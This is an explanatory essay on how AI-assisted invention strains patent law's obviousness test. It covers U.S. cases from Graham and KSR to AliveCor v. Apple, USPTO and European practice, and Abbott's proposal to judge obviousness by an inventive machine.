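# AI-assisted invention, the patent test of obviousness, and competition among AI developers

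## How patent law decides what is obvious, and why AI unsettles it

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Patent offices refuse an application, even for something new, if the invention would have been obvious before the filing date to a worker of ordinary skill in the field. Courts strike down patents that should have been refused on that ground. American lawyers call the ground obviousness, and European law has the same requirement under the name inventive step. The worker is imaginary, so examiners and judges decide in each case what such a person would have known and could have done, and they compare the invention with that.

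For a long time, the tools of this imagined worker drew little attention. Many inventors now use AI models to propose molecules, search through designs and write code, and the results are called AI-assisted inventions (as distinct from inventions about AI itself). Scholars, courts and patent offices therefore disagree about whether the imagined worker should have these models too, and if so, which ones. The answer determines how many of these inventions can be patented. It also affects frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, which compete with one another both in selling the tools and in making inventions.

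### The patent bargain and the trade secret

A patent is an exchange. The inventor publishes a description that lets others in the field make and use the invention, and in return gets the right to stop them from doing so until about twenty years after the filing date. That right applies even against someone who developed the same invention independently. Once the patent expires, anyone may use the invention.

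In *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the reasoning behind this exchange to Thomas Jefferson, who sat on the first board that examined American patents. Jefferson saw a patent as, in the Court's words, "a reward, an inducement, to bring forth new knowledge", and did not think inventors had a natural right to their ideas. He opposed granting patents for small details or obvious improvements because every patent burdens the public.

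An inventor who doesn't want to disclose an invention in exchange for a patent can keep it secret instead. Trade-secret law protects valuable information for as long as its holder takes reasonable care to keep it secret, with no application and no fixed term. The holder can sue an employee who takes the documents to a rival, but not a rival who works out the same thing alone or buys the product and takes it apart. Once the information is public, the protection is permanently lost. The choice between a patent and secrecy therefore depends largely on how much an outsider can see. Secrecy is nearly worthless for a car's pedal mechanism, because anyone who buys the car can inspect it, but a way of running a chemical reactor can stay secret inside the plant for decades.

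Patent offices normally publish an application eighteen months after the first filing, often before an examiner has decided on it. An applicant who is then refused for obviousness may end up with neither a patent nor a secret, so an inventor who expects a refusal has a reason not to apply. In the United States, however, applicants who don't file abroad can ask the office not to publish.

### Section 103 and the steps of Graham

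The American rule began in 1851, when the Supreme Court in *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* rejected a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal, because any competent mechanic could have made the change. Judges then argued for a century about what "invention" meant, until Congress replaced the word with a test in 1952, in section 103 of the Patent Act (35 U.S.C. 103). The United States Patent and Trademark Office reprints the current text in its manual for examiners, in the chapter *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (USPTO, 2024). The test compares the claimed invention "as a whole" with the prior art, meaning everything publicly available before the filing date. If the differences would have been obvious at that date to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", the office must refuse the patent. American lawyers shorten the phrase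 to PHOSITA, but "skilled person" is easier to read.

Section 103 ends with a sentence that matters more now than when Congress enacted it in 1952: "Patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made." Congress wanted inventions to be treated the same whether they came from long work or sudden insight. For AI, this seems to mean that an examiner may not refuse a patent merely because the inventor got the idea from a model. It also seems to mean that an inventor who spent five years in the lab earns no credit for that time if the skilled person would have found the answer in an afternoon.

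Obviousness is separate from inventorship, which concerns who can be named as the inventor on a patent application. The Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2024, updated 2026). The USPTO's November 2025 guidance applies the same inventorship test whether or not AI was used. A person who conceived the complete invention with a model's help can therefore be its inventor, but may still lose the patent because the result was obvious.

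In Graham, the Supreme Court set out the steps for deciding obviousness under section 103. The judge or examiner establishes the scope and content of the prior art, then the differences between it and the claimed invention, then the level of ordinary skill in the field, and decides obviousness against that background. The Court also allowed evidence from outside the technical comparison, called secondary considerations, such as commercial success, a long-felt but unmet need, and the failure of others. Examiners now also consider unexpected results. Such evidence helps judges who are not engineers, and it offers some protection against hindsight, because an invention is less likely to seem easy in retrospect when others tried and failed to make it.

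Long-felt need, rivals' failures and commercial success do not always save a patent. In a case decided together with Graham, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a spray pump with a cap that let insecticide makers ship it ready-mounted in the bottle without leaks. The industry had wanted such a device for years, the rival manufacturer Calmar had tried and failed to make one, and the patented pump sold well. The Court still found it obvious. After the concessions its owner had made to the examiner, the invention differed from earlier devices only by a small change in the seal, and a 1953 patent on caps for pouring spouts already showed nearly the same seal. Apparently no one in the insecticide business had looked up that patent, but the Court thought this irrelevant because the skilled person is assumed to have read everything pertinent. It also disregarded every failed attempt from before 1953,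 because those engineers had lacked the seal design that made the problem easy.

In the same case, some of the parties had accused the Court of quietly raising the standard over the previous decades. The opinion replied that the standard had stayed the same while technology had advanced, so that the inventor of a better mousetrap "has a long path to tread before reaching the Patent Office". Anyone who wants the skilled person to have AI can rely on this passage, since it keeps the test the same while the skilled person becomes more capable as the field advances. But the passage is about knowledge and the neighbouring sciences that a modern worker ought to follow, and the justices were not thinking of a tool that does part of the reasoning.

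### All the knowledge, ordinary ability

To determine the level of skill in a field, examiners and judges usually turn to *In re GPAC Inc.* (1995), decided by the Federal Circuit, which hears almost all American patent appeals. The case concerned a system for removing asbestos from buildings that kept air flowing into the work area so that fibres could not escape. The judges listed five factors that may bear on skill: the type of problems in the field, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology, and the education of people working in the field. A court need not use all five, and one may outweigh the rest. The patent owner's experts described asbestos workers as people with practical experience and little engineering education. The court gave that some weight but set the level higher because the work is dangerous, technically demanding and heavily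 regulated.

The patent owner had a reason to argue that workers in the field had modest skill. The more capable the skilled person is assumed to be, the more an invention must achieve to count as non-obvious. The treatise chapter *Graham Factor (3)* notes that those who challenge a patent typically argue for a higher level of skill.

The court in GPAC was far more generous about what the skilled person knows. Courts presume that this person knows all the relevant prior art, which includes art from the field itself and anything from other fields that bears on the same problem. In GPAC that included dampers from ventilation systems and the window flaps of camping tents, whose makers had already solved the sealing problem by cutting the flap a little larger than the hole. The skilled person is presumed to know the tent patents even though no real asbestos contractor has read them.

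The person of ordinary skill is thus presumed to know all the relevant prior art but to have only average talent. The USPTO tells its examiners to ask what would have been obvious to this person, rather than to the inventor, a judge, a layman or the geniuses of the field. It is less clear how much skill to assume. Meara (2002), in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art*, complained that the Federal Circuit had listed factors for deciding this but had given remarkably little guidance on them. None of the five factors explicitly includes equipment. AI would most likely be considered under the speed of innovation or the sophistication of the technology, but a court would have to interpret those factors to include it.

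Search engines fit patent law's hypothetical skilled person because they only bring real workers closer to the knowledge of the prior art that the law already assumes. A model that suggests which two documents to combine, and predicts what the combination will do, adds to that person's ability, which courts have deliberately kept ordinary.

### KSR and ordinary creativity

In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much talent "ordinary" includes. The patent covered an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed pivot, and all of its parts were already known. One earlier patent, Asano, showed an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot. Others showed pedal sensors, and one of these, Smith, included advice to mount the sensor on the support rather than on the footpad, where moving wires wear out. Cars were switching to computer-controlled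 throttles, so designers needed electronic pedals.

A district court had found the invention obvious without a trial, but the Federal Circuit reversed, holding that the dispute needed a trial. Under its rule, a combination of known parts was obvious only if something taught, suggested or motivated the combination. It applied this rule strictly. Asano's designer had been working on a different problem (keeping the force on the pedal constant), so a person looking for a simpler electronic pedal would have had no reason to consult Asano. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and held the invention obvious. It agreed that someone must identify a reason for combining old parts, because nearly all inventions consist of old parts. But the reason may come from market demand, from any known problem in the field or from common sense, and need not appear in a document. The Court described the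 skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", a contrast that is harder to draw now that AI supplies some of the creativity.

KSR also revived an argument that the lower court had ruled out, that an invention can be obvious because it was obvious to try. The Court required a design need or market pressure to solve a problem, and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions. A skilled person then has good reason to try the known options, and if this leads to "the anticipated success", the product probably owes more to ordinary skill than to innovation. The USPTO's manual expresses the last condition as a reasonable expectation of success, which rules out lucky guesses and searches with no idea where to look.

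The lower court worried about hindsight, because the steps to an answer look short once people know it. The justices agreed that this was a danger and rejected only the remedy, a rigid rule that kept common sense out. A duty to give reasons replaced that rule. The USPTO's *Updated Guidance for Making a Proper Determination of Obviousness* (2024) reminds examiners that they cannot simply write "common sense"; they have to explain, with evidence, why the skilled person would have made the change. A footnote defers the question of how AI affects the test.

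KSR made obviousness easier to prove, and researchers have since tried to measure how firms reacted. But the decision did not make every combination of old parts obvious. The Court's own counterexample was the Adams battery, from an earlier case. The battery used water instead of acid, and its electrodes were magnesium and cuprous chloride. Each change replaced one known material with another, but the literature had warned against electrodes of that type and the battery worked unexpectedly well, so the Court had upheld the patent.

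### One seal, two skilled persons

A hypothetical case shows where an AI model changes whether an invention is obvious. A rubber seal in hot-water pumps cracks after about 1,000 hours, and every manufacturer wants a better one. The literature describes 400 additives that slow the ageing of rubber and gives test results for each one alone. A company applies for a patent on a seal that contains two of these additives, A and B, and lasts 5,000 hours. Nobody has published a combination of A and B or hinted that they help each other.

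The skilled person, with a library and a laboratory, knows all 400 additives, and the cracking gives her a reason to look for something better. But 400 additives make 79,800 possible pairs. Testing them all would take about 150 years if each ageing test takes two weeks and her oven holds twenty samples, and she has read nothing that would help her decide where to begin. The options are finite, but nobody has narrowed them to a few predictable ones, so the seal is not obvious.

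Suppose she also has a model that was trained on the published ageing data and was available to anyone in the trade before the filing date. She describes the cracking and asks for the ten most promising pairs. The model ranks A with B fourth. On similar past problems, four in ten of its top suggestions worked. Testing all ten pairs takes half the oven, and in two weeks she has a better seal. Under KSR's reasoning, the seal now looks obvious because she had a known need, a short list and reason to expect success. The prior art, the differences from it and her education are the same as before.

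That conclusion could be challenged on two points. First, KSR refers to *identified* solutions and *known* options, and nobody had identified A with B until she typed her request. A strict reader would say that an option a tool could produce on demand is not yet known, while a looser reader would say that it was within her "technical grasp", another of the Court's phrases. KSR does not settle this, because nothing in the case depended on a tool that generates options. Second, it is unclear which probability should be used to judge the expectation of success. A with B alone had a 40 percent chance of working, but the chance that at least one of the ten pairs would work was above 99 percent, if the failures are independent of one another. Neither KSR nor the manual's formula contains a number, and a court could consider either figure.

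In other versions of the case, the model would not change the outcome. If an article had already paired A with a close chemical relative of B, the seal would have been obvious without the model. If the model had ranked the pair 30,000th, perhaps because its training literature contained warnings against mixing the two, as there were for Adams's electrodes, the seal would be patentable with or without the model. The same is probably true if the model predicted 1,500 hours and the seal lasted 5,000, since that is an unexpected result. AI changes what counts as obvious mostly where there are too many candidates for people to search and the published data are good enough for a machine to narrow them down.

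It also changes the weight of the secondary evidence. Twenty years of failure by other seal makers would normally support the patent, but the Court's treatment of the sprayer suggests that those failures would lose most of their force if they all happened before the model came out. If three companies with the same model arrive at the same seal within a month, that would count against the patent. The USPTO's manual quotes case law that treats near-simultaneous invention as strong evidence of the level of ordinary skill.

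The example makes the problem too easy by assuming a single model that the whole trade uses and whose record everyone knows. In *The Struggling Hypothetical*, a study of AI in drug discovery, Ni (2026) doubts that courts will find such a model. Developers disclose little about their models and training data, and the same system may not give the same output twice, so it is hard to say which model is the average one. Results also depend on how a worker tunes the model and chooses the data, and it is unclear how much of that is ordinary creativity. When a project combines chemistry, biology and machine learning, it is also unclear which field is the relevant one. Ni reads *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025) as a Federal Circuit endorsement of a skilled person with access to machine-learning algorithms, which makes these questions harder to postpone.

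### Two ways to get the bar wrong

If the standard for obviousness stays the same while AI tools improve, people will get patents on results that anyone could have gotten by asking an AI. The U.S. Supreme Court said in KSR that patents on advances that would have come in the ordinary course slow progress and can take value away from earlier inventions. The seal maker's competitors would owe royalties for twenty years on a result that each of them could have reached in two weeks. Cheap search also lets one company get many such patents. Courts can cancel them later, but only after somebody has paid for a lawsuit, and the Court had warned in Graham that relying on litigation to weed them out weakens the patent system.

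If the bar for a patent is too high, companies can struggle to recover what they spend on testing. Finding a candidate may cost little compared with the years of testing that follow, and a competitor who can copy the finished product doesn't need to repeat the tests. Drugs are the standard example. Ni cites estimates of between $314 million and $4.46 billion for the research and development of one new medicine. If the molecule is obvious because a model would have proposed it, the company loses the patent on the molecule itself, which is often what it relied on to recover that money. Section 103 does not separately consider the cost of proving that something works. That cost counts only indirectly, for instance when the tests produce unexpected results.

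This second error is harder to see, because a project that a company dropped when it expected no patent leaves no record, while an undeserved patent is a public document that a rival can challenge. The first error seems more serious for the seal, since its tests took two weeks, but the second may well be more serious for a medicine. Section 103 applies the same obviousness test to both products.

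### Why this reaches AI developers

Frontier developers both sell AI models and invent things themselves. If courts assume that the skilled person has the tools ordinary workers use, each widely adopted model makes patents slightly harder to get, for the developer's customers and for its own machine-learning inventions. For a new training method or a molecule its model found, the developer must then choose between an uncertain patent, secrecy and open publication. A developer with a stronger, unreleased model could also find things that workers using the public version would not. Those inventions could pass the obviousness test even though the developer's released models have made it harder for others to pass. This last point is an inference from the word "ordinary" in section 103; neither Graham nor KSR dealt with a tool that only one company has.

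## AliveCor v. Apple and the position of the patent offices

Ni relies mainly on the Federal Circuit's decision in *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2025) to argue that the skilled person should be treated as having AI. AliveCor owned three patents on detecting arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat that can cause cardiac arrest. A light sensor in a smartwatch tracks the wearer's pulse by measuring changes in blood flow. Software compares the pulse data with the wearer's activity level, because a fast pulse is normal during exercise but suspicious at rest. If the pulse looks abnormal for that level of activity, the device prompts the wearer to use a second sensor to take an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

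Machine learning appeared only in some of the dependent claims, the numbered sentences in a patent that add a feature to an earlier claim. Claim 7 of one patent, for example, covered the method of claim 1 when a machine-learning algorithm determines whether there is an arrhythmia. None of the claims required a particular type of algorithm.

Apple challenged the patents before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the part of the USPTO that reviews patents after grant. It relied on an earlier patent application by Shmueli for a wrist device that monitored the pulse with light and called for an ECG when it detected an irregularity. For the machine-learning claims, Apple added two papers. In 1997, Hu and colleagues built a program that sorted heartbeats in ECG recordings by combining a classifier trained on many patients with one fitted to a short recording from the individual patient. In 2012,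 Li and Clifford used machine learning to reduce false arrhythmia alarms in intensive care, with up to 114 features taken from ECG, light-sensor and sometimes blood-pressure signals. Although neither paper was about a watch, the Board found the claims obvious, partly because people in the field already had "both interest and success in adapting machine learning to various biomedical applications".

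The Federal Circuit agreed. AliveCor wanted to limit each paper to the particular use of machine learning it described. The judges refused, citing the remark in KSR that the skilled person is not an automaton, and held that such a person could apply machine learning to light-sensor data even if neither paper disclosed that exact use. Because AliveCor had claimed machine learning in general, Apple only had to show that machine learning in general was an obvious choice.

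AliveCor might have saved some claims with evidence it didn't give the Board. In a parallel case at the International Trade Commission, which can ban infringing imports, a judge also thought the technical case for obviousness was strong. But the judge upheld several claims because of some commercial success and unusual praise from the industry, some of it in a respected medical journal. AliveCor didn't bring this evidence or the judge's decision to the Board's attention. On appeal, it argued that Apple should have handed the evidence over, but the Federal Circuit said AliveCor had raised the point too late. The ruling kept the Commission from enforcing a ban on certain Apple Watch imports, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Escapes Watch Ban as Court Nixes Heart-Monitor Patents* (2025).

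### Part of the watch, or a tool for inventing it

In AliveCor, machine learning was part of the claimed invention. The Board and the court asked whether a designer of heart monitors would have thought of including it in the monitor, much as the Supreme Court asked in KSR whether a pedal designer would have thought of adding a sensor. Neither the Board nor the court considered whether the designer would have used machine learning to invent the monitor.

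Ni reads the decision more broadly and concludes that a drug researcher of ordinary skill can arguably use any such algorithm in the prior art, whatever field it was made for, modify it, and run it on other types of data.

The opinion supports part of this. A published algorithm is prior art, and a skilled person may apply it to a neighbouring problem. If someone had published an algorithm that predicts how additives slow the ageing of rubber, the law would presume that the seal maker in the earlier example knew about it. But to call her seal obvious, a court would also have to find that she would have run the algorithm on her problem, that it would have ranked the winning pair near the top, and that she would have had reason to trust the result. The judges in AliveCor did not have to consider these questions, because the algorithm in that case was used to detect arrhythmias in a patient,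 not to find new products.

Ni also points to one of the three Board decisions, which allowed the skilled person to be a member of an interdisciplinary team with backgrounds such as computer science and cardiology. He considers this finding implicitly affirmed, though the judges didn't discuss it. They did discuss AliveCor's complaint that Apple's expert, Bernard Chaitman, knew too little about machine learning, and they accepted the Board's answer that ordinary skill in this field did not require advanced expertise in the subject. The vague claims may explain this rather modest standard. A patent on a specific training method would presumably require a skilled person with more expertise.

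Even on the narrow reading, the decision means that a company that adds unspecified machine learning to a known device will struggle to get a valid patent if others have published similar uses. However, this affects inventions about AI, and a court could apply the decision in full while still assuming that the skilled person invents without AI.

For tools that help find the invention, *In re Kubin* (2009) is the closer precedent. The claimed invention was the gene for a protein that scientists already knew. Isolating a gene had once been uncertain work, but as Ni recounts, the Federal Circuit relied on the "well-known and reliable nature" of cloning and sequencing techniques to hold that a skilled person could have expected to succeed. Better laboratory tools had made the result predictable, and therefore obvious. In *Pfizer v. Apotex* (2007), which Ni also cites, the same court accepted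 that a technique can be routine even if it takes a great deal of time and money, so the expense of the work does not necessarily help the inventor.

The reasoning in Kubin would apply to an AI model if the model is both well known and reliable. Reliability is the harder condition to meet. Someone who clones the gene for a known protein knows that the gene exists and uses a procedure that normally finds it. A model that ranks molecules or additives gives only probabilities. A court might not consider the seal maker's model reliable, since each of its top suggestions had a four-in-ten chance of working.

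### The USPTO's open question

The USPTO could have told its examiners how to apply this reasoning to AI when it updated its obviousness guidance in February 2024, but it left AI out and promised further notices "as warranted". Such guidance instructs examiners but does not have the force of law, and an applicant cannot appeal merely because an examiner failed to follow it.

Two months later the USPTO asked for public comment on the matter in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to WilmerHale's *USPTO Requests Comments Regarding AI's Impact* (2024), the request contained fifteen questions about prior art, the skilled person's knowledge and the resulting decisions on patentability. One question, listed in the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *US Patent and Trademark Office Requests Comments on Impact of AI*, was whether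 the "person" in the obviousness test has to be human.

The USPTO's *Impact of the Proliferation of AI on Prior Art Listening Session Slides* include more practical questions. One is how the Office should determine which AI tools are in common use, and whether it should presume that a skilled person in a given field knows and uses them. This raises the problem of the average model again, which an examiner would have to solve for each application. The Office also asked whether its limits on using documents from other fields still make sense, given that AI can search every field at once.

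The law firm Baker Botts, in *Patent Obviousness In The AI Era* (2025), found a clear divide in the replies. Many organisations thought AI should affect the level of skill. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, suggested asking how far AI speeds up innovation or makes the technology in a field more sophisticated, two of the GPAC factors. The High Tech Inventors Alliance, which represents large technology companies, expected the level of skill to rise generally in fields where AI helps people innovate. The Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for strong patent rights, also accepted that AI can raise the level by letting inventors draw on more fields. Some commenters wanted to give the skilled person state-of-the-art AI. More cautious commenters would include only models that existed before the filing date, trained on the data and with the methods of that time.

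Other organisations wanted to leave the skilled person unchanged. Some argued that AI, like calculators and computers, merely improves abilities people already have. This is a weak reason for leaving AI out, because today's skilled person has a calculator, a computer and, since Kubin, the standard techniques for cloning genes. If AI is like earlier tools, it should enter the test in the same way.

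The Innovation Alliance, a coalition of patent-owning companies, argued that AI adds nothing because the law already presumes that the skilled person has access to all relevant prior art. That is a good argument about search tools, but not about models that add to the person's ability.

Drug companies objected on other grounds, which Ni summarises. In July 2024, Amgen, a biotechnology company, told the Office that a person with access to AI has extraordinary skill, whereas the test calls for ordinary skill. The same month, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the industry's trade association, described the use of AI in drug discovery as recent and highly experimental, and noted that different areas of technology use AI to very different degrees. Both objections depend partly on how many people have the tools, since an ability stops being extraordinary once most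 laboratories have it. PhRMA's point about uneven use should hold for longer, because it means a court can infer little about one field from a finding about another. Ni answers that limited adoption can affect how much skill a court assumes, but cannot justify ignoring AI altogether.

Baker Botts expects broad claims to become easier to challenge if the Office or the courts assume that the skilled person has access to AI. Patent owners would then settle for narrower claims and pay more to defend them.

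### What the Office has done since

The USPTO's November 2025 guidance on inventorship describes AI systems as tools that human inventors use and, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026), compares them to laboratory equipment and research databases. The comparison helps applicants on inventorship, because using equipment does not stop a person from being the inventor, but it may hurt them on obviousness. If an AI model is like laboratory equipment, Kubin suggests that the skilled person is presumed to have it once it is well known and reliable. The USPTO has not drawn that conclusion, and a court could treat inventorship and obviousness separately.

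The most recent statements on obviousness come from a webinar on April 29, 2026. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026) reports that Stefano Karmis, the Office's acting deputy chief policy officer for patents, said the Office was monitoring the growing capabilities of a skilled person with AI tools. Further guidance was possible, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

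The Office has been developing generative AI for its own examiners. At the time of the webinar, examiners were not allowed to use it for official examination, though the Office had given supervisors a tool to try out. The planned functions include suggesting combinations of earlier documents and drafting reasons why an invention would have been obvious. Any program that analyses obviousness needs some assumption about the skilled person.

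Messinger reports in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* that, when asked about this, Karmis and Barry Schindler, the deputy commissioner for patents, said the Office's specifications for these models require a conventional skilled person, meaning one without a wide-ranging AI tool. They added that the Office was still watching the case law. Their answer is the clearest indication of the Office's working position, but officials have not made it a rule.

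The requirement may be hard to meet. A language model trained on a vast technical literature can connect documents that an ordinary engineer would never have put together, and instructing it to imagine someone without AI does not remove that ability. If examiners accepted its drafts too readily, they could raise the standard for patentability without anyone having decided to. This is a conjecture about tools that were still in trials, and the Office has promised that examiners will still make the decisions and must be able to trace every suggestion to a source. Stanford Law School's *Patent Examiners Lead, Tools Support* (2026), which announced a talk Schindler was to give that August as acting commissioner, also emphasized human judgment.

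The Office's AI search doesn't yet look strong enough to have such an effect. Since October 2025 a pilot programme has sent applicants up to ten documents that an AI search ranks as most relevant to their invention. IPWatchdog quotes an attorney who found three of the ten "at best tangentially relevant" and the other seven useless. By mid-April 2026 the Office had received 169 petitions for the programme's 3,200 places.

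### The best available equipment

Article 56 of the European Patent Convention sets the same basic test as section 103. The European Patent Office assumes that the skilled person has average knowledge and ability, and the means for routine work and experiments that are normal in the field. Those means could include AI, and a chemistry model would presumably count once chemists normally used it. This is an inference from general wording, not from a ruling on AI.

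European examiners also ask whether the skilled person *would* have arrived at the invention, not just whether they *could* have. This matters when a model produces thousands of candidates, because the right molecule may be on its list, but a researcher with no reason to pick it out would not have arrived at it.

The English Court of Appeal went further on equipment in *Genentech Inc.'s Patent*, reported in 1989. It treated the skilled person as a team with "the best available equipment" and asked whether that team could have reached the solution without exceeding "the permitted maximum of inventive thinking". Gurgula, a legal scholar whose work Ni reviews, builds on the remark about equipment and would give the skilled person the best AI available at the time of the invention.

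The choice between the best model and an ordinary one can decide a case. Suppose most seal makers use a model that ranks the pair of additives in a new seal 30,000th. A better model, released a month before the filing date and tried by hardly anyone in the trade, ranks the pair fourth. The seal is patentable if the skilled person is assumed to use the usual model, because that person would not have found it, but it is probably obvious under Gurgula's proposal.

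Under Gurgula's approach, courts would not have to identify an average model. Ni objects that the approach has no basis in American law, where the statute refers to ordinary skill. He also doubts that a judge could identify which model was best several years earlier, especially if the technology has advanced sharply since, and he expects hindsight to make the invention look easier than it was. Drawing on Dornis, he further objects that if courts made the best model the standard, the company that owns it would find it harder than before to patent what the model produced.

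In the English remark, the court allowed the team any amount of equipment but limited its inventive thinking. This distinction works well enough for a centrifuge or a sequencing machine, which contributes no ideas, but a model that proposes the solution is equipment that does contribute ideas. Someone applying the Genentech formula would have to decide whether that contribution counts towards the permitted maximum of inventive thinking. If it does, using the best available AI could make a solution *less* obvious in law, because the team would have needed too much inventive thinking to reach it. Gurgula's proposal requires that the model's contribution not count towards the maximum.

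### Whether the test can adapt unaided

Some scholars think courts need no new rule. Romm (2021) would count the tools available to a skilled person as prior art and assume that this person has "the good sense to use" them. Schellekens (2022) expects the bar to rise automatically as more sophisticated AI becomes a normal tool. Ni discusses both and replies that neither offers steps for working out what a person with such tools could do.

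Kubin supports Romm and Schellekens, since the court took account of better tools without any change in the statute. But a court can only do this if it looks closely at how people in the field work, and often the description of the skilled person is little more than a list of qualifications. In a 2021 drug case that Ni cites, the Board accepted a doctorate in a relevant subject with two years' experience, a master's degree with five, or a bachelor's degree with seven. These requirements would be the same whether the researcher worked with a pipette or an AI model. Whalen urges that judges' instructions explicitly cover the tools inventors use. Abbott also complains that the current standard neglects machines, and he proposes judging obviousness by an inventive machine, meaning an AI system that does what would make a human an inventor.

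*The Ghost in the Patent System* (Pedraza-Farina and Whalen, 2022) examines how courts treat the skilled person. It compares inventions that join distant technical fields with inventions that join closely related ones, which is a useful test of the optimistic view. When the fields are far apart, it is harder to say what an ordinary worker would know, so judges ought to explain themselves more fully. Ni reports that the judges did not discuss the skilled person in significantly more depth in those cases. Pedraza-Farina and Whalen also warn that KSR leaves judges free to decide what counts as common sense, which increases the risk of hindsight.

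However, judges may have said little about interdisciplinary skill because the fields in question were not yet interdisciplinary at the time, as an earlier study cited by Ni suggests (Vishnubhakat and Rai, 2015). The depth of a judge's discussion is also only a rough guide to whether the judge was right. Still, AI presents courts with the same sort of difficulty, a skilled person whose abilities come partly from another field, and Ni's study gives little reason to expect that courts will examine it closely without being prompted.

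How the obviousness test adapts to AI will depend largely on who supplies the evidence. In a lawsuit, the challenger has every reason to prove that the whole trade was using a certain model before the filing date. An examiner has no challenger to gather that evidence and may not know that the applicant used AI. Truong (2024) proposes requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI so that the Office can see which tools are ordinary. Ni points out that this could expose confidential information about the models, and that in May 2024 the Office declined to add a general duty of this kind. Karmis named disclosure as another issue under review in 2026. Without such a duty, the test will probably adapt first in litigation over patents valuable enough to fight about, while examiners continue to grant others on the assumption that the skilled person works without AI.

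## Abbott's proposal to judge obviousness by an inventive machine

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, physician and patent attorney, would build AI into the obviousness test rather than wait for litigants to raise it. *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) starts from the idea that the skilled person represents the average worker in a field and must become more capable as that worker does. Abbott goes further than giving the worker better tools. He argues that once machines do most of the inventing in a field, the average worker there is a machine, and examiners should ask what would be obvious to that machine.

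### From a worker with AI to the AI alone

Abbott divides the change into five stages, with rough dates based partly on expert forecasts of the time.

| Who invents | Whom the examiner should imagine | When Abbott expected it, writing in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People | A person | The past |
| Mostly people, sometimes specialised AI | A person using AI | The present |
| People and specialised AI, competing | A person using AI, or a specialised AI, depending on the field | Short term |
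| Specialised and general AI, both ahead of people | A general AI that can use specialised ones | Medium term, perhaps 25 years |
| Superintelligent AI | Superintelligent AI | Long term |

Abbott thought that by 2019 courts should already have been judging obviousness from the standpoint of a person using AI rather than an unaided person. Researchers were using computers to search the literature, analyse data and simulate designs, so he wanted courts to add "technologies used by active workers" to the five factors that GPAC lists for the level of skill.

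Abbott sets a stricter condition for replacing the skilled person with an inventive machine, which is that using such a machine must be the standard means of research in the field or on the particular problem. Wide use of software is not enough. Excel is used in a great deal of inventing, but it only applies known methods to known problems. Abbott thinks much the same of IBM's AI system Watson when it matches the mutations in a patient's genome to treatments already in the medical literature. If Watson instead analyzed unpublished clinical data and found that a drug worked against a mutation nobody had linked to that drug, he would call it inventive, because such findings have traditionally been patentable.

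Since the condition can apply to one problem at a time, a field need not switch to the machine standard all at once. Abbott expected machines to take over the search for new uses of existing drugs, which depends on patterns in large data sets, while people still did most of the research on new drug targets. He suggests using the Patent Office's existing narrow subclasses to separate such areas. The last trigger is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Once it exists, the machine standard would apply in every field.

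Abbott concedes that "a person using an inventive machine" and "an inventive machine" lead to the same outcome, since either way the average worker can invent. He prefers the second wording because it makes clear that the machine does the inventing. He would also loosen or abolish the rule that keeps prior art from unrelated fields out of the obviousness test. The rule exists because no human inventor could follow every field, a limit that doesn't apply to a machine.

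### The reproduction test

Under Abbott's proposal, an examiner would first find out how far the field relies on inventive machines. If they are the standard, she would pick the machine or machines that best represent the average worker, then decide whether the invention would have been obvious to them.

To show how this would work, Abbott reuses an old lawsuit between Mobil and Amoco over zeolites, minerals that serve as catalysts in oil refining. In the real case, Mobil's expert said the skilled person would have a bachelor's degree, Amoco's expert said a doctorate, and the court settled on a master's degree with two or three years' experience. Abbott then imagines the same dispute in 2019, when the researcher with the master's degree also has a computer like Watson. The computer holds data on every catalyst in every industry and can test a design that the researcher proposes, along with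 a set of variations. If the new zeolite closely resembles a catalyst already used to make ammonia, the court may well find it obvious. In a third version, about ten years later, researchers specify how active and stable the catalyst must be and a machine designs it, and by then the machine has become the standard for judging obviousness.

Choosing the machine is awkward. Suppose one system has 35 percent of the market and another has 20 percent. If only the market leader counted, its own inventions would look obvious more often than those of its competitors, so Abbott would use several machines. The patent office could refuse a patent if any one of them would have found the invention, or only if all of them would have. He prefers the second rule because it rewards a machine that outperforms the others. But under that rule, the weakest machine determines the standard. If the leading model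 ranks the seal maker's pair of additives fourth and the runner-up ranks it 30,000th, the seal gets a patent even though more than a third of the trade could have found it in two weeks. Abbott recognizes this danger and suggests excluding machines below some market share, though he admits the cutoff would be arbitrary.

For the last step, he suggests asking whether the standard machine could independently reproduce the invention with sufficient ease. In the catalyst case, the machine might get all the prior art and public data and one day to produce an answer. Without such a limit the test would be meaningless, because a computer that generates semi-random designs will hit on almost anything eventually. (Abbott rules out giving it 7.5 million years.)

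The proposal is attractive because judges would no longer have to imagine whether an invention they have already seen would have been obvious to a hypothetical skilled person. They would instead decide a question of fact, though settling it might take more evidence. Abbott expected this evidence to come mostly from expert witnesses who know the machine, until general AI is so common that the Patent Office can query it directly. Others have since proposed running an actual model from before the filing date.

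### Why everything ends up obvious

Abbott means the title "Everything Is Obvious" literally. A machine's inventions are patentable only while the machine is ahead of the standard. Once most of the field uses it, the standard rises to its level and its output becomes ordinary by definition. After that, an applicant needs a better machine, an insight that the standard machines could not easily reproduce, or data that nobody else has. But software costs almost nothing to copy, so the better machine may soon become the standard too, and Abbott expects more advanced machines to need less private data. If machines keep improving without limit, commonly used ones will eventually be able to reproduce every invention.

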